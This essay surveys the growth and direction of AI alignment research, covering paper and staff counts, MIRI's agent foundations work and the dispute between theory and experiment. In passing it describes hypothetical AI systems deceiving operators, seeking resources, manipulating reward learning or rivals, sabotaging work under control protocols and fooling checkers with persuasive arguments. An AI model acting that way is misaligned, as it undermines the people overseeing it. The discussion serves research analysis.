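The figures come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which mainly studies whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and classed the paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A model then reread the safety and ethics papers, dropped those that treated safety or ethics as a side note, and gave each remaining paper a topic.

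This left 2,182 safety papers, of which 37 were on agent foundations and alignment theory. The table compares the first and last years. The counts for each topic are calculated from Silva and Oduro's percentages.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
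| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |

In 2020, there were as many papers on agent foundations as on attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations combined. By 2025, those four areas had almost a hundred times as many papers as agent foundations. Yet there were two more agent foundations papers in 2025 than in 2020, and the years in between averaged just under six. Interpretability also lost a large part of its share of papers, even though its number of papers rose more than twentyfold.

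The conferences nearly tripled in size, and agent foundations' share of all accepted papers roughly halved, from about 0.09% to 0.04%. Its share of safety papers fell by a factor of almost 30, mostly because safety research grew.

Silva and Oduro warn that the shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers, which includes 2020. If the model misfiled two of the six papers that year, the true share was 12%. Errors of that size are quite possible, since a second model from a different developer repeated the work and agreed with the first on a paper's group of topics 85% of the time.

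The definition of safety affects the results even more. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They put learning theory under general machine learning, so a paper on which solutions gradient descent prefers would count only if its abstract made safety a main concern. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness and uncertainty. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications, they found that their own first pass had classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. A broader definition would make the total for 2020 much larger and the share of agent foundations much smaller, so the fall in that share would also be smaller.

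Proofs remain fairly common in other kinds of safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from before November 2023. About 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. These proofs typically limit a system's error or show that it will respect some constraint. The review classed mathematical papers about ideal rational agents separately, under theoretical frameworks.

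### Work that the conferences missed

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, got a very different result because they included the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss ideas. They analysed 2,138 forum posts and 707 preprints. A language model turned each item's title and abstract, or its opening paragraphs, into a list of 768 numbers, so that items with similar content had similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the items into five clusters, and the researchers looked at who had written the most in each cluster before naming it.

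Foundations was the largest cluster, with 988 items, compared with 593 for the cluster that includes language models. Kirchner and colleagues described it as where the field began and where most of its seminal work was done. Foundations work appeared mainly on the forum, while applied work appeared mainly as preprints. The five most prolific foundations authors account for up to 45% of the cluster, while the top five in the language model cluster account for at most 13% of theirs. Stuart Armstrong alone has 154 foundations items.

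On Kirchner and colleagues' map of the field, foundations research was largely disconnected from applied research. When they added more preprints, some of the gap between foundations and research on reinforcement learning agents filled in. The map depends on the wording of titles and openings, so it doesn't show whether people in one cluster read or cited work in another.

Conference counts miss most of what theorists wrote. *Corrigibility* appeared at a workshop, *Functional Decision Theory* was a preprint, and *Embedded Agency* began as a series of forum posts. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and forums, so they would have excluded all three even if the works had been recent enough. They also left out journals, which excluded Kosoy's 2025 paper on slot machine problems. As Juric, Sandic and Brcic point out in *AI safety* (2020), MIRI further reduced what could be counted by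 deciding, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work.

Forum counts probably err in the other direction. A post of a few paragraphs counts as one item, and so does *Logical Induction*, which is more than a hundred pages long. If theorists post every partial idea while experimenters wait until they have a finished paper, the counts will overstate theory's share of the work.

When the numbers are this small, the date assigned to a paper can matter. Riedel and Deibel, who built a database of safety research in 2020, cite "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares. It had been available since at least 2017 but counted towards 2020, when a journal published it. Riedel and Deibel also found that the largest safety organisations produced fewer technical papers in 2020 than in 2019, and they couldn't explain why. If that drop was real, 2020 is a poor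 baseline for measuring growth. They call the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "massive".

Some surveys were unlikely to find agent foundations work because of what they searched for. Juric and colleagues searched for eleven areas, including reward hacking and distribution shift but not decision theory or self-reference. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Work on AI risk that was more philosophical appeared only in an extra cluster that they call a "grab bag", and they judged about 41% of that cluster's papers relevant to safety.

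Finding papers through citations instead of search terms doesn't remove the problem. For *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* (2026), Corm started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out the ones on safety. Corm acknowledges that this method underrepresents blog posts and favours topics close to the starting papers.

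### Twelve people out of 620

Counting staff avoids having to decide what counts as a paper. A September 2025 list of 70 organisations that do or once did technical safety research gives a total of about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at the active ones. Three active organisations work on agent foundations: Dovetail Research with 5 people, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. The Alignment Research Center, which the list classifies under theoretical research, has 4. Together, these four organisations have 12 people, or about 2% of the total.

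By these figures, MIRI's decision to end its technical research, which the list dates to 2024, reduced the staff working on agent foundations from 18 to 8. The list also includes MIRI among the non-technical organisations, with 5 people working on advocacy. The conference data would not show this drop because MIRI had been publishing so little.

The list also assigns each organisation to a single category, so some mathematical work is counted under other categories. Timaeus (8 people), whose researchers use singular learning theory, and Simplex (2 people), which studies how networks represent beliefs about hidden states, are both listed under interpretability. Adding them to the 12 brings the total to 22, or 3.5%. The UK AI Security Institute (50 people) is listed under evaluations, so anyone there who works on the complexity theory of debate is counted as an evaluator.

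Readers objected that the list measures the number of people at organisations known for AI safety rather than the number who work on it. Many academics work on safety without using the label, and one reader, who works in academic safety research, expected this undercount to outweigh any overcounting. The compiler agreed that such people were missing. The same reader asked how the compiler had found the organisations and pointed to Chinese research institutes as a likely gap. The compiler replied that an AI research tool had helped find organisations and that the staff estimates were based on their websites. The list also contains mistakes. For example, Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

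The undercount is probably largest at AI companies. The list has 15 people at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, but a separate survey of technical safety research reports more than 500 people, mostly at such companies, adjusting models' behaviour through training. If those people count as alignment researchers, the share working on agent foundations is well below 2%. On the other hand, the list has few independent researchers, who do much of the work on foundations. John Wentworth, for example, isn't on it.

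### One year of output

That survey also lists papers and posts from the year to November 2025, grouped by research programme. It has 10 items under agent foundations, 44 under sparse coding and 57 under red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their weaknesses. But agent foundations is a narrow heading here. The survey lists tiling agents (4 items), natural abstractions (10) and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (6) separately. The four headings together have at most 30 items, since some may appear under more than one.

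Silva and Oduro found only 2 conference papers in six years whose main topic was control, meaning ways to get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to sabotage it. The survey lists 22 items on control in one year. Silva and Oduro also found just 14 papers on scheming and deception. Much of the research on these topics consists of experiments on language models and needs no logic or decision theory, so a topic's absence from the main conferences is weak evidence that its mathematics deterred researchers. Topics that are new, or that researchers mostly pursue outside universities, may be just as rare there.

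The survey's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they admit that they mostly capture work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. This probably undercounts work on foundations, where much of the effort goes into finding out what the problem is. One reader reported that three titles listed for their own organisation were false, although the links were correct, and that a critique listed alongside them didn't seem to exist. Such errors won't change a comparison between 10 and 57, but they make small differences less reliable.

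### When the growth came

If the arrival of new systems explains the change in alignment research, each topic should have grown soon after the systems that made it testable. The counts mostly fit this. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in their robustness clusters before 2014. Two papers then showed that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misread it completely, in one case confidently classifying a school bus as an ostrich. Research on such failures grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017, several years before capable language models arrived.

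Reward learning grew more steadily. Its most cited papers date from 2000 to 2009, and Toner and Acharya suggest this is because interest in robots had been steadier than interest in deep learning. Juric and colleagues date the general growth of safety research from 2015 and attribute it mainly to interpretability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh date it from 2016 and assume deep learning was part of the cause.

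The largest increase came later, when the number of safety papers Silva and Oduro counted rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, or from 1.5% to 4.0% of all accepted papers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Researchers need several months to write a paper and conferences need several more to review it, so 2024 is about when one would expect the effect of these releases to appear. Papers on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards all increased as companies deployed chat models, which also fits this explanation.

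Governments also began to set up safety institutes in 2023, and Silva and Oduro connect the increase with safety's growing influence in institutions that year. Annual totals can't separate the effect of having a model to test from that of having a new employer or grant that pays for testing it.

The ideas also changed well before the numbers did. The two machine learning agendas of 2016 described reward hacking, scalable oversight and distribution shift eight years before the jump in conference papers, so that growth can't have prompted them. The counts are therefore better evidence about why so many people joined than about who first chose the direction.

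Papers on agent foundations did not become rarer, so language models don't seem to have drawn many theorists away from conferences. Dovetail Research and Orthogonal even started in 2022 and 2023, as capable models were arriving. MIRI's withdrawal in 2024 is the large exception, and we can learn the reasons for it only from what its researchers said, not from these counts.

### Counts and causes

Several explanations could account for the roughly flat line, which averages about six papers a year. Perhaps few newcomers knew enough logic, or enjoyed it enough, to join. They may also have thought the problems unimportant, or found nobody to pay them. Settling the matter would require data on people who considered agent foundations and chose something else, and none of these datasets include them. The datasets also don't record what the authors studied at university, which is needed to test whether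 mathematical training affects the choice of problem.

The counts are also hard to interpret because "agent foundations" names both a set of problems and a style of mathematics. Ontology identification was on MIRI's list in 2014, but a paper that now tries to find out whether a network knows about a hidden theft would probably count as interpretability. Cullen and colleagues' shutdown experiments began with a question from decision theory, but they consist of training neural networks, so a classifier might well file them under alignment training. When researchers restate an old problem in new mathematics, the counts can show foundations shrinking and another topic growing, although the problem is the same.

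Measuring how often this happens would require labeling each paper's problem and mathematics separately and following individual authors from one paper to the next. Silva and Oduro have already used a model to label whether each paper used formal theory or offered a proof, and they plan to release the labels. Researchers could then search the papers without proofs for MIRI's old problems.

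## Why researchers changed direction: the dispute between theory and experiment

Researchers often said at the time why they were changing direction, which counts of papers and staff can't show. Some changed their methods but kept the same view of how AI would develop, which helps to separate changes in that view from other reasons for moving.

### The case for prosaic AI

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on prosaic AI, his term for advanced AI built by scaling known methods, without new insight into how intelligence works. He thought a large neural network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking, and that the whole system might reach human level if researchers added simple components such as memory and trained it with reinforcement learning. He put the chance of this at more than 10%.

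Christiano saw no way to make such a system do what its owners wanted. A system trained to run a company for profit might outcompete companies run by people, influence governments, and manipulate its rivals. The shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward.

His argument needed only a fairly low probability of prosaic AI. He guessed that an hour of alignment research might matter ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and an early arrival made prosaic AI more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that prosaic AI has a 10% chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late. Multiplying each probability by how much the research would matter gives prosaic AI a weight of 0.1 × 10, or 1, and all the other kinds together 0.9 × 1, or 0.9.

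Christiano also thought researchers would gain little by waiting for the real systems. If the most likely design has a 50% chance of being the one people eventually build, knowing the right design in advance could at most double the value of working on alignment now. If nobody could align prosaic AI, he wanted to find that out early, because developers would then need to coordinate.

Jessica Taylor, who had co-written MIRI's machine learning agenda, compared Christiano's reasons with MIRI's. Both sides started by expecting highly capable systems to seek resources and deceive their operators by default, a forecast that doesn't favour any particular mathematics. They disagreed about whether good reasoning has simple principles behind it. MIRI's researchers thought it did, and that training a network on a confusing task only hides the confusion. For example, a network might learn to guess which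 mathematical statements are true without researchers learning how to reason under logical uncertainty. Christiano thought the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology.

Taylor's comparison also partly supports the view that mathematical tools influenced both sides. MIRI had reached problems such as naturalized induction by relaxing the assumptions behind an ideal agent, and Taylor saw no clear argument that these were parts of the problem people cared about. She traced Christiano's method to his technical experience, which led him to expect that almost every technical problem was either solvable or impossible for a good reason. For example, a learner may have no way to tell which of its models will work on data unlike its training data. He therefore alternated between proposing solutions and looking for obstacles that would defeat them all. He later worked in much the same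 way with Cotra and Xu on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. He seems to have chosen which systems to study because of his forecast and to have approached them as his training had taught him.

### MIRI runs out of time

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme and kept most of it secret. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, based on new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the outset. He expected that any advanced system built on the principles used in 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress on robustness. Machine learning's success therefore led MIRI to look for a replacement, while Christiano looked for ways to align machine learning systems.

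Soares also wrote that MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and had required an extremely close fit in research taste. This is the most direct evidence that a toolkit affected who entered the field, although it concerns a single employer. The new programme was open to engineers from many backgrounds, but the staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language with close links to mathematics, and often thought about that code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic. Soares added that people who weren't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

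He reported that nobody on the project expected it to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he expected advanced AI. It had received more than $6 million that year and chose not to hold a fundraiser, so lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI didn't adopt the experimenters' approach either. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most other people's proposals and expected their own next directions to look different.

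The same update gives an account close to Krugman's account of filtering. MIRI wrote that research often gets stuck because people are using the wrong "lenses" or lack a simple formalism for testing an intuition. One of its examples of a useful new framework was infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described as a way to apply learning theory to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it.

MIRI's forecasts continued to change. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky told a group of invited researchers that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed to begin generalising. He saw no way to solve the problem through hard work alone. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, and turned towards public advocacy in 2023.

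ChatGPT and GPT-4 did affect the second decision. In a strategy statement from early 2024, MIRI (2024) said that these systems had impressed some of its staff more than expected, and that politicians and the public had taken extinction risk more seriously than expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away. MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote, saying she thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers.

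In June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue its work independently. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". So the arrival of capable systems gave experimenters something to test, but led MIRI's leaders to conclude that they had too little time left for theory.

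Lack of time is also a comfortable reason to stop, since it allows that the research might have succeeded eventually. A commenter on the 2024 strategy statement suggested a less comfortable explanation for the slow progress, which is that the researchers' basic concepts might have been wrong. By the commenter's estimate, only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same concepts. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. MIRI's statements don't rule out this explanation, and Soares had listed flawed theory as a possible cause in 2020.

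In a fundraising discussion (MIRI, 2025), a MIRI employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team a clear success for its time. The employee also thought a larger research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

The team's departure is a small test of the funding explanation. Its members planned to continue the same research after losing MIRI as their employer, so MIRI's money had probably affected where they worked more than what they worked on. MIRI may have had a larger effect on other people. One commenter thought many had taken its admission of defeat to mean that every approach of this kind was doomed.

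### Leike and Christiano change methods

Jan Leike's expertise in ideal agents didn't confine him to studying them. He began with the theory of AIXI and was still publishing on it with Hutter in 2015, but two years later he was helping to train agents from human comparisons.

Leike didn't abandon the old mathematics. In its 2020 update, MIRI mentions a theoretical paper that he, then at DeepMind, wrote with Stuart Armstrong, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg. They worked out when an agent that is still learning its reward can manipulate the learning process, and how to prevent this. By then Leike was using both experiments and theory to study rewards that agents learn from people.

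Leike later led a team at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever that aimed to solve alignment within four years. Both left in 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to MIRI, Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Unlike theorists, experimenters depend on whoever controls the computers, so funding and company priorities may strongly influence which ideas anyone tests, even if they have little influence on who thinks of them.

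Christiano's career is more useful for separating forecast from method. According to Filan (2021), he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and then moved to ARC. He worked first on the logic of FairBot, then on learning from comparisons and on debate at OpenAI, and returned to theory at ARC with heuristic explanations. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

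His forecast hardly changed during this time. In an online discussion in June 2026, he quoted his 2016 case for prosaic AI as evidence that some theorists had long expected systems like today's. He held much the same forecast when he turned to experiments and when he returned to theory, so the forecast alone can't explain his choice between them. The availability of systems to test doesn't explain his return to theory either, because he left OpenAI just as language models were becoming much more useful for experiments. Two careers are a very small sample, though, and both men are well known partly because they worked in more than one tradition.

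### The charge against theory

Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover would be empirical, measured both by hours worked and by credit deserved for reducing that risk. Among people who shared her view of the problem, she tended to be more excited about those running experiments. ARC was the main exception, and she disclosed that its founder was her husband.

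Cotra credited early theorists like Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with making others aware of the alignment problem sooner and describing some of its outlines. She compared them to the founder of a company, whose share may fall to about 10% as the company grows. She was much less impressed by attempts to solve the problem with things like logical induction.

Another researcher replied that five years of experiments had mostly made AI more capable and brought almost no progress on alignment. Cotra answered that a reader looking for new insights would miss most of the value of this work. For instance, if models learn to find faults in each other's answers, people can supervise more capable systems. The first steps look boring, but they produce skills and software that later steps need.

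*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar criticism of Christiano's return to theory, because progress in deep learning has been empirical. A commenter in another discussion went further and called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". The commenter said that its assumptions, such as unlimited computing power and a strict boundary around the agent, had stopped fitting real AI systems by the mid-2010s, but many people kept working on it, partly because theory is fun and experiments involve drudgery. The commenter admitted to having given up the approach too late for that reason. Researchers first persuaded to take AI risk seriously by game theory arguments might also have been reluctant to doubt those arguments. This is only one person's account, though an unusually frank one.

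In 2023, David Manheim defended mathematical work with arguments that would hold even if theory were far from a solution. He pointed out that many machine learning researchers study problems that theorists identified years earlier. He also argued that it is uncertain when advanced AI will arrive, and that methods good enough for systems near human level may fail on much more capable ones. He thought moving money or people from theory to experiments would gain little, because research on language models was no longer so short of funds and the people likely to do mathematical work aren't all equally suited to machine learning. He also considered theory less likely than most safety research to make AI more capable by accident. A reader disagreed with this last point, and had held back several ideas about agents for over a year because they seemed useful for building better planners.

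Manheim's historical point is the strongest. MIRI wrote about agents seizing their reward channel and learning the wrong goal from good examples before anyone could demonstrate either in a capable trained agent. But these warnings came mostly from thinking informally about ideal agents and required few theorems, so Cotra could credit them to theory and still doubt that more work on logical induction would help. The point about people is harder for her to answer, because a logician who would make a mediocre experimenter might contribute more through theory, even if experiments are more valuable on average.

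### The charge against experiment

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), John Wentworth says he thinks most researchers pick problems they can easily study and avoid the ones that matter. He opens with the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would settle on a shared approach and progress faster, but he now considers that hope "basically dead".

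Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2021. He thought people liked projects they knew would succeed and produce a publishable paper, and that this ruled out real research from the start. He believed Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but praised him as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas. That he praised Christiano despite also disagreeing with his forecast suggests that he was objecting to the choice of easy problems, whatever the method.

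Wentworth explains the pattern by saying that people flinch from hard problems, and that those argued out of one excuse soon find another. His explanation is difficult to test, because any defence of an experiment can count as another excuse. One reader objected that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince the reader's friends that their research was doomed, and the reader was fairly sure he couldn't. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised, also rejected his blanket dismissal and defended work on sparse autoencoders and debate.

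Theorists can also favor problems that are easy to study, since MIRI's 2014 rule required problems to be tractable. But the rule also required them to be critical, so it wasn't simply a preference for easy work. Experimenters can defend their choice of problems in the same way if they have an argument that what they learn from current models will apply to later ones.

That argument was central to a dispute in June 2026. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, wrote that almost nobody was working on alignment, which they defined as making sure that superintelligent systems have human values or follow instructions. They listed ARC, probably Sequent (a newly announced organisation), parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. They left out most tests of dangerous capabilities and most work on controlling or understanding current models. They later called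 their original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to refer to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment".

Christiano replied that probably a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, in which he included research on supervision, honesty, reward hacking and the internals of networks. He agreed that incremental improvements had attracted much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability, which he thought many people underrated. He wrote that there was a real chance other methods would fail if AI began to improve very quickly. But he found the standard arguments for dismissing incremental work unpersuasive. The two sides disagreed about whether the work of these few hundred people would help with superintelligence, not about what that work was.

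In other comments on *PSA*, one person claimed that since the eighteenth century nearly every new science had grown out of trial and error, guided by a narrow understanding, with theory usually coming later. Another offered general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein published his field equations in 1915 after years of theoretical work, and it took another century for a detector to confirm the gravitational waves he predicted. A third objected that trial and error requires people to survive their errors. Somebody would have to build a superintelligent system to experiment on aligning it, and the first failure might kill everyone.

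The last objection is the most serious, but it applies in full only to the final step. Researchers can check whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next, and each success makes the next step look safer. But they can't check in advance whether a sufficiently capable system will behave differently from all the previous ones. Theory could help here, but only if the theorist has described the future system correctly.

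### Research that nobody can test or prove

Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on handing alignment research over to AI systems, asks how people could tell whether the resulting work is any good. They can check some research by experiment, as in biology, and some by formal proof, as in mathematics. He calls the rest conceptual research. It includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Wei Dai had earlier made a similar point in reply to Taylor's comparison of Christiano and MIRI, writing that people's opinions tend to diverge without controlled experiments or mathematical proofs.

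Carlsmith puts work on the nature of agency, and on formalising the concepts used in alignment, in the conceptual group, though one might expect agent foundations to belong with mathematics. This seems right, because while anyone with the training can check Soares and colleagues' proofs about the shutdown button, people can only argue about whether their five requirements describe what we should want from such an agent. The reviewers who assessed MIRI's papers in 2016 also mostly questioned whether the problems mattered.

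Experiments have the same weakness as proofs. Anyone can repeat the test in which an agent runs past the coin, but repeating it won't show how far the result applies to a system cleverer than its designers. Each side's charge of bias therefore depends on a judgement about relevance that neither proofs nor present experiments can settle, which helps to explain why the dispute has lasted for a decade.

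Research can also move from one of Carlsmith's groups to another. He classes the early papers on debate as conceptual because nobody could test the main idea properly at the time, but later models made better tests possible. He thinks people will probably need more conceptual research to build a safe superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts without a major advance that has to rest on argument alone. His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking everything else.

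### When AI systems can prove theorems

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a computer can often check the proofs line by line. In 2021 Soares named good theorem proving as one of the few remaining gaps between existing systems and human-level general AI. He thought any system that could do it well would be very close to that level. The immediate effect for alignment theorists is that proofs take much less work. Small groups can attempt results they would once have left alone, and researchers with good ideas but modest mathematical skill can contribute more.

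An AI prover might have found the faulty definition of stability in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate theorem sooner, but someone would still have had to choose a definition strong enough to make the theorem true and weak enough for real arguments to satisfy. Nobody has formally defined a fair decision problem or a natural universal prior either, because nobody knows what those definitions should require. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem.

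Fast automated proofs could nonetheless make it easier to choose definitions. A theorist could propose a definition, have an AI system derive its consequences, and reject it if one of them is absurd. Soares and colleagues did this by hand when they found that their indifferent agent would build an arm to press its own shutdown button. If each round took an hour instead of months, theorists would get some of the quick feedback that experimenters have. But this works only when an absurd consequence is easy to recognise, and a definition with no obviously absurd consequences can still describe the wrong thing.

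If AI systems can quickly settle any formally stated question, researchers may also be tempted to choose questions they already know how to state formally. Vague problems would then get even less attention than before, just as economists once dropped the argument about factories and poverty traps largely because they did not know how to formalize it.

Researchers had already been discussing using AI to help with theory. When a reader asked in 2023 whether language models could speed up mathematical safety research, Manheim agreed that general systems could help. But he expected them to do at least as much to make AI more capable, which he thought would be a net loss, and he would have preferred a pause on more capable language models. In the 2026 discussion of *PSA*, one participant offered a largely AI-assisted collection of the main problems in aligning superintelligence and invited others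 to work on its machine-checkable proofs.

Another participant in that discussion thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because theory is hard to connect with language models, which people had built by trial and error without understanding intelligence. Someone replied that ARC's work does connect, since its methods are meant to apply directly to such models. Better provers would do little to address this complaint, because the hard part is finding statements that are true of real networks and also matter for safety.

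Researchers could ask AI systems to supply the definitions as well, but would then have to trust what the systems supplied. In the 2021 discussion, one participant suggested that people could safely check an untrusted AI system's arguments and proofs even if they couldn't have found them themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent system could write English arguments that fooled its readers. Checking a proof by machine rules out false steps, but it doesn't catch a definition of "safe" that looks right to a person and leaves out an important case.
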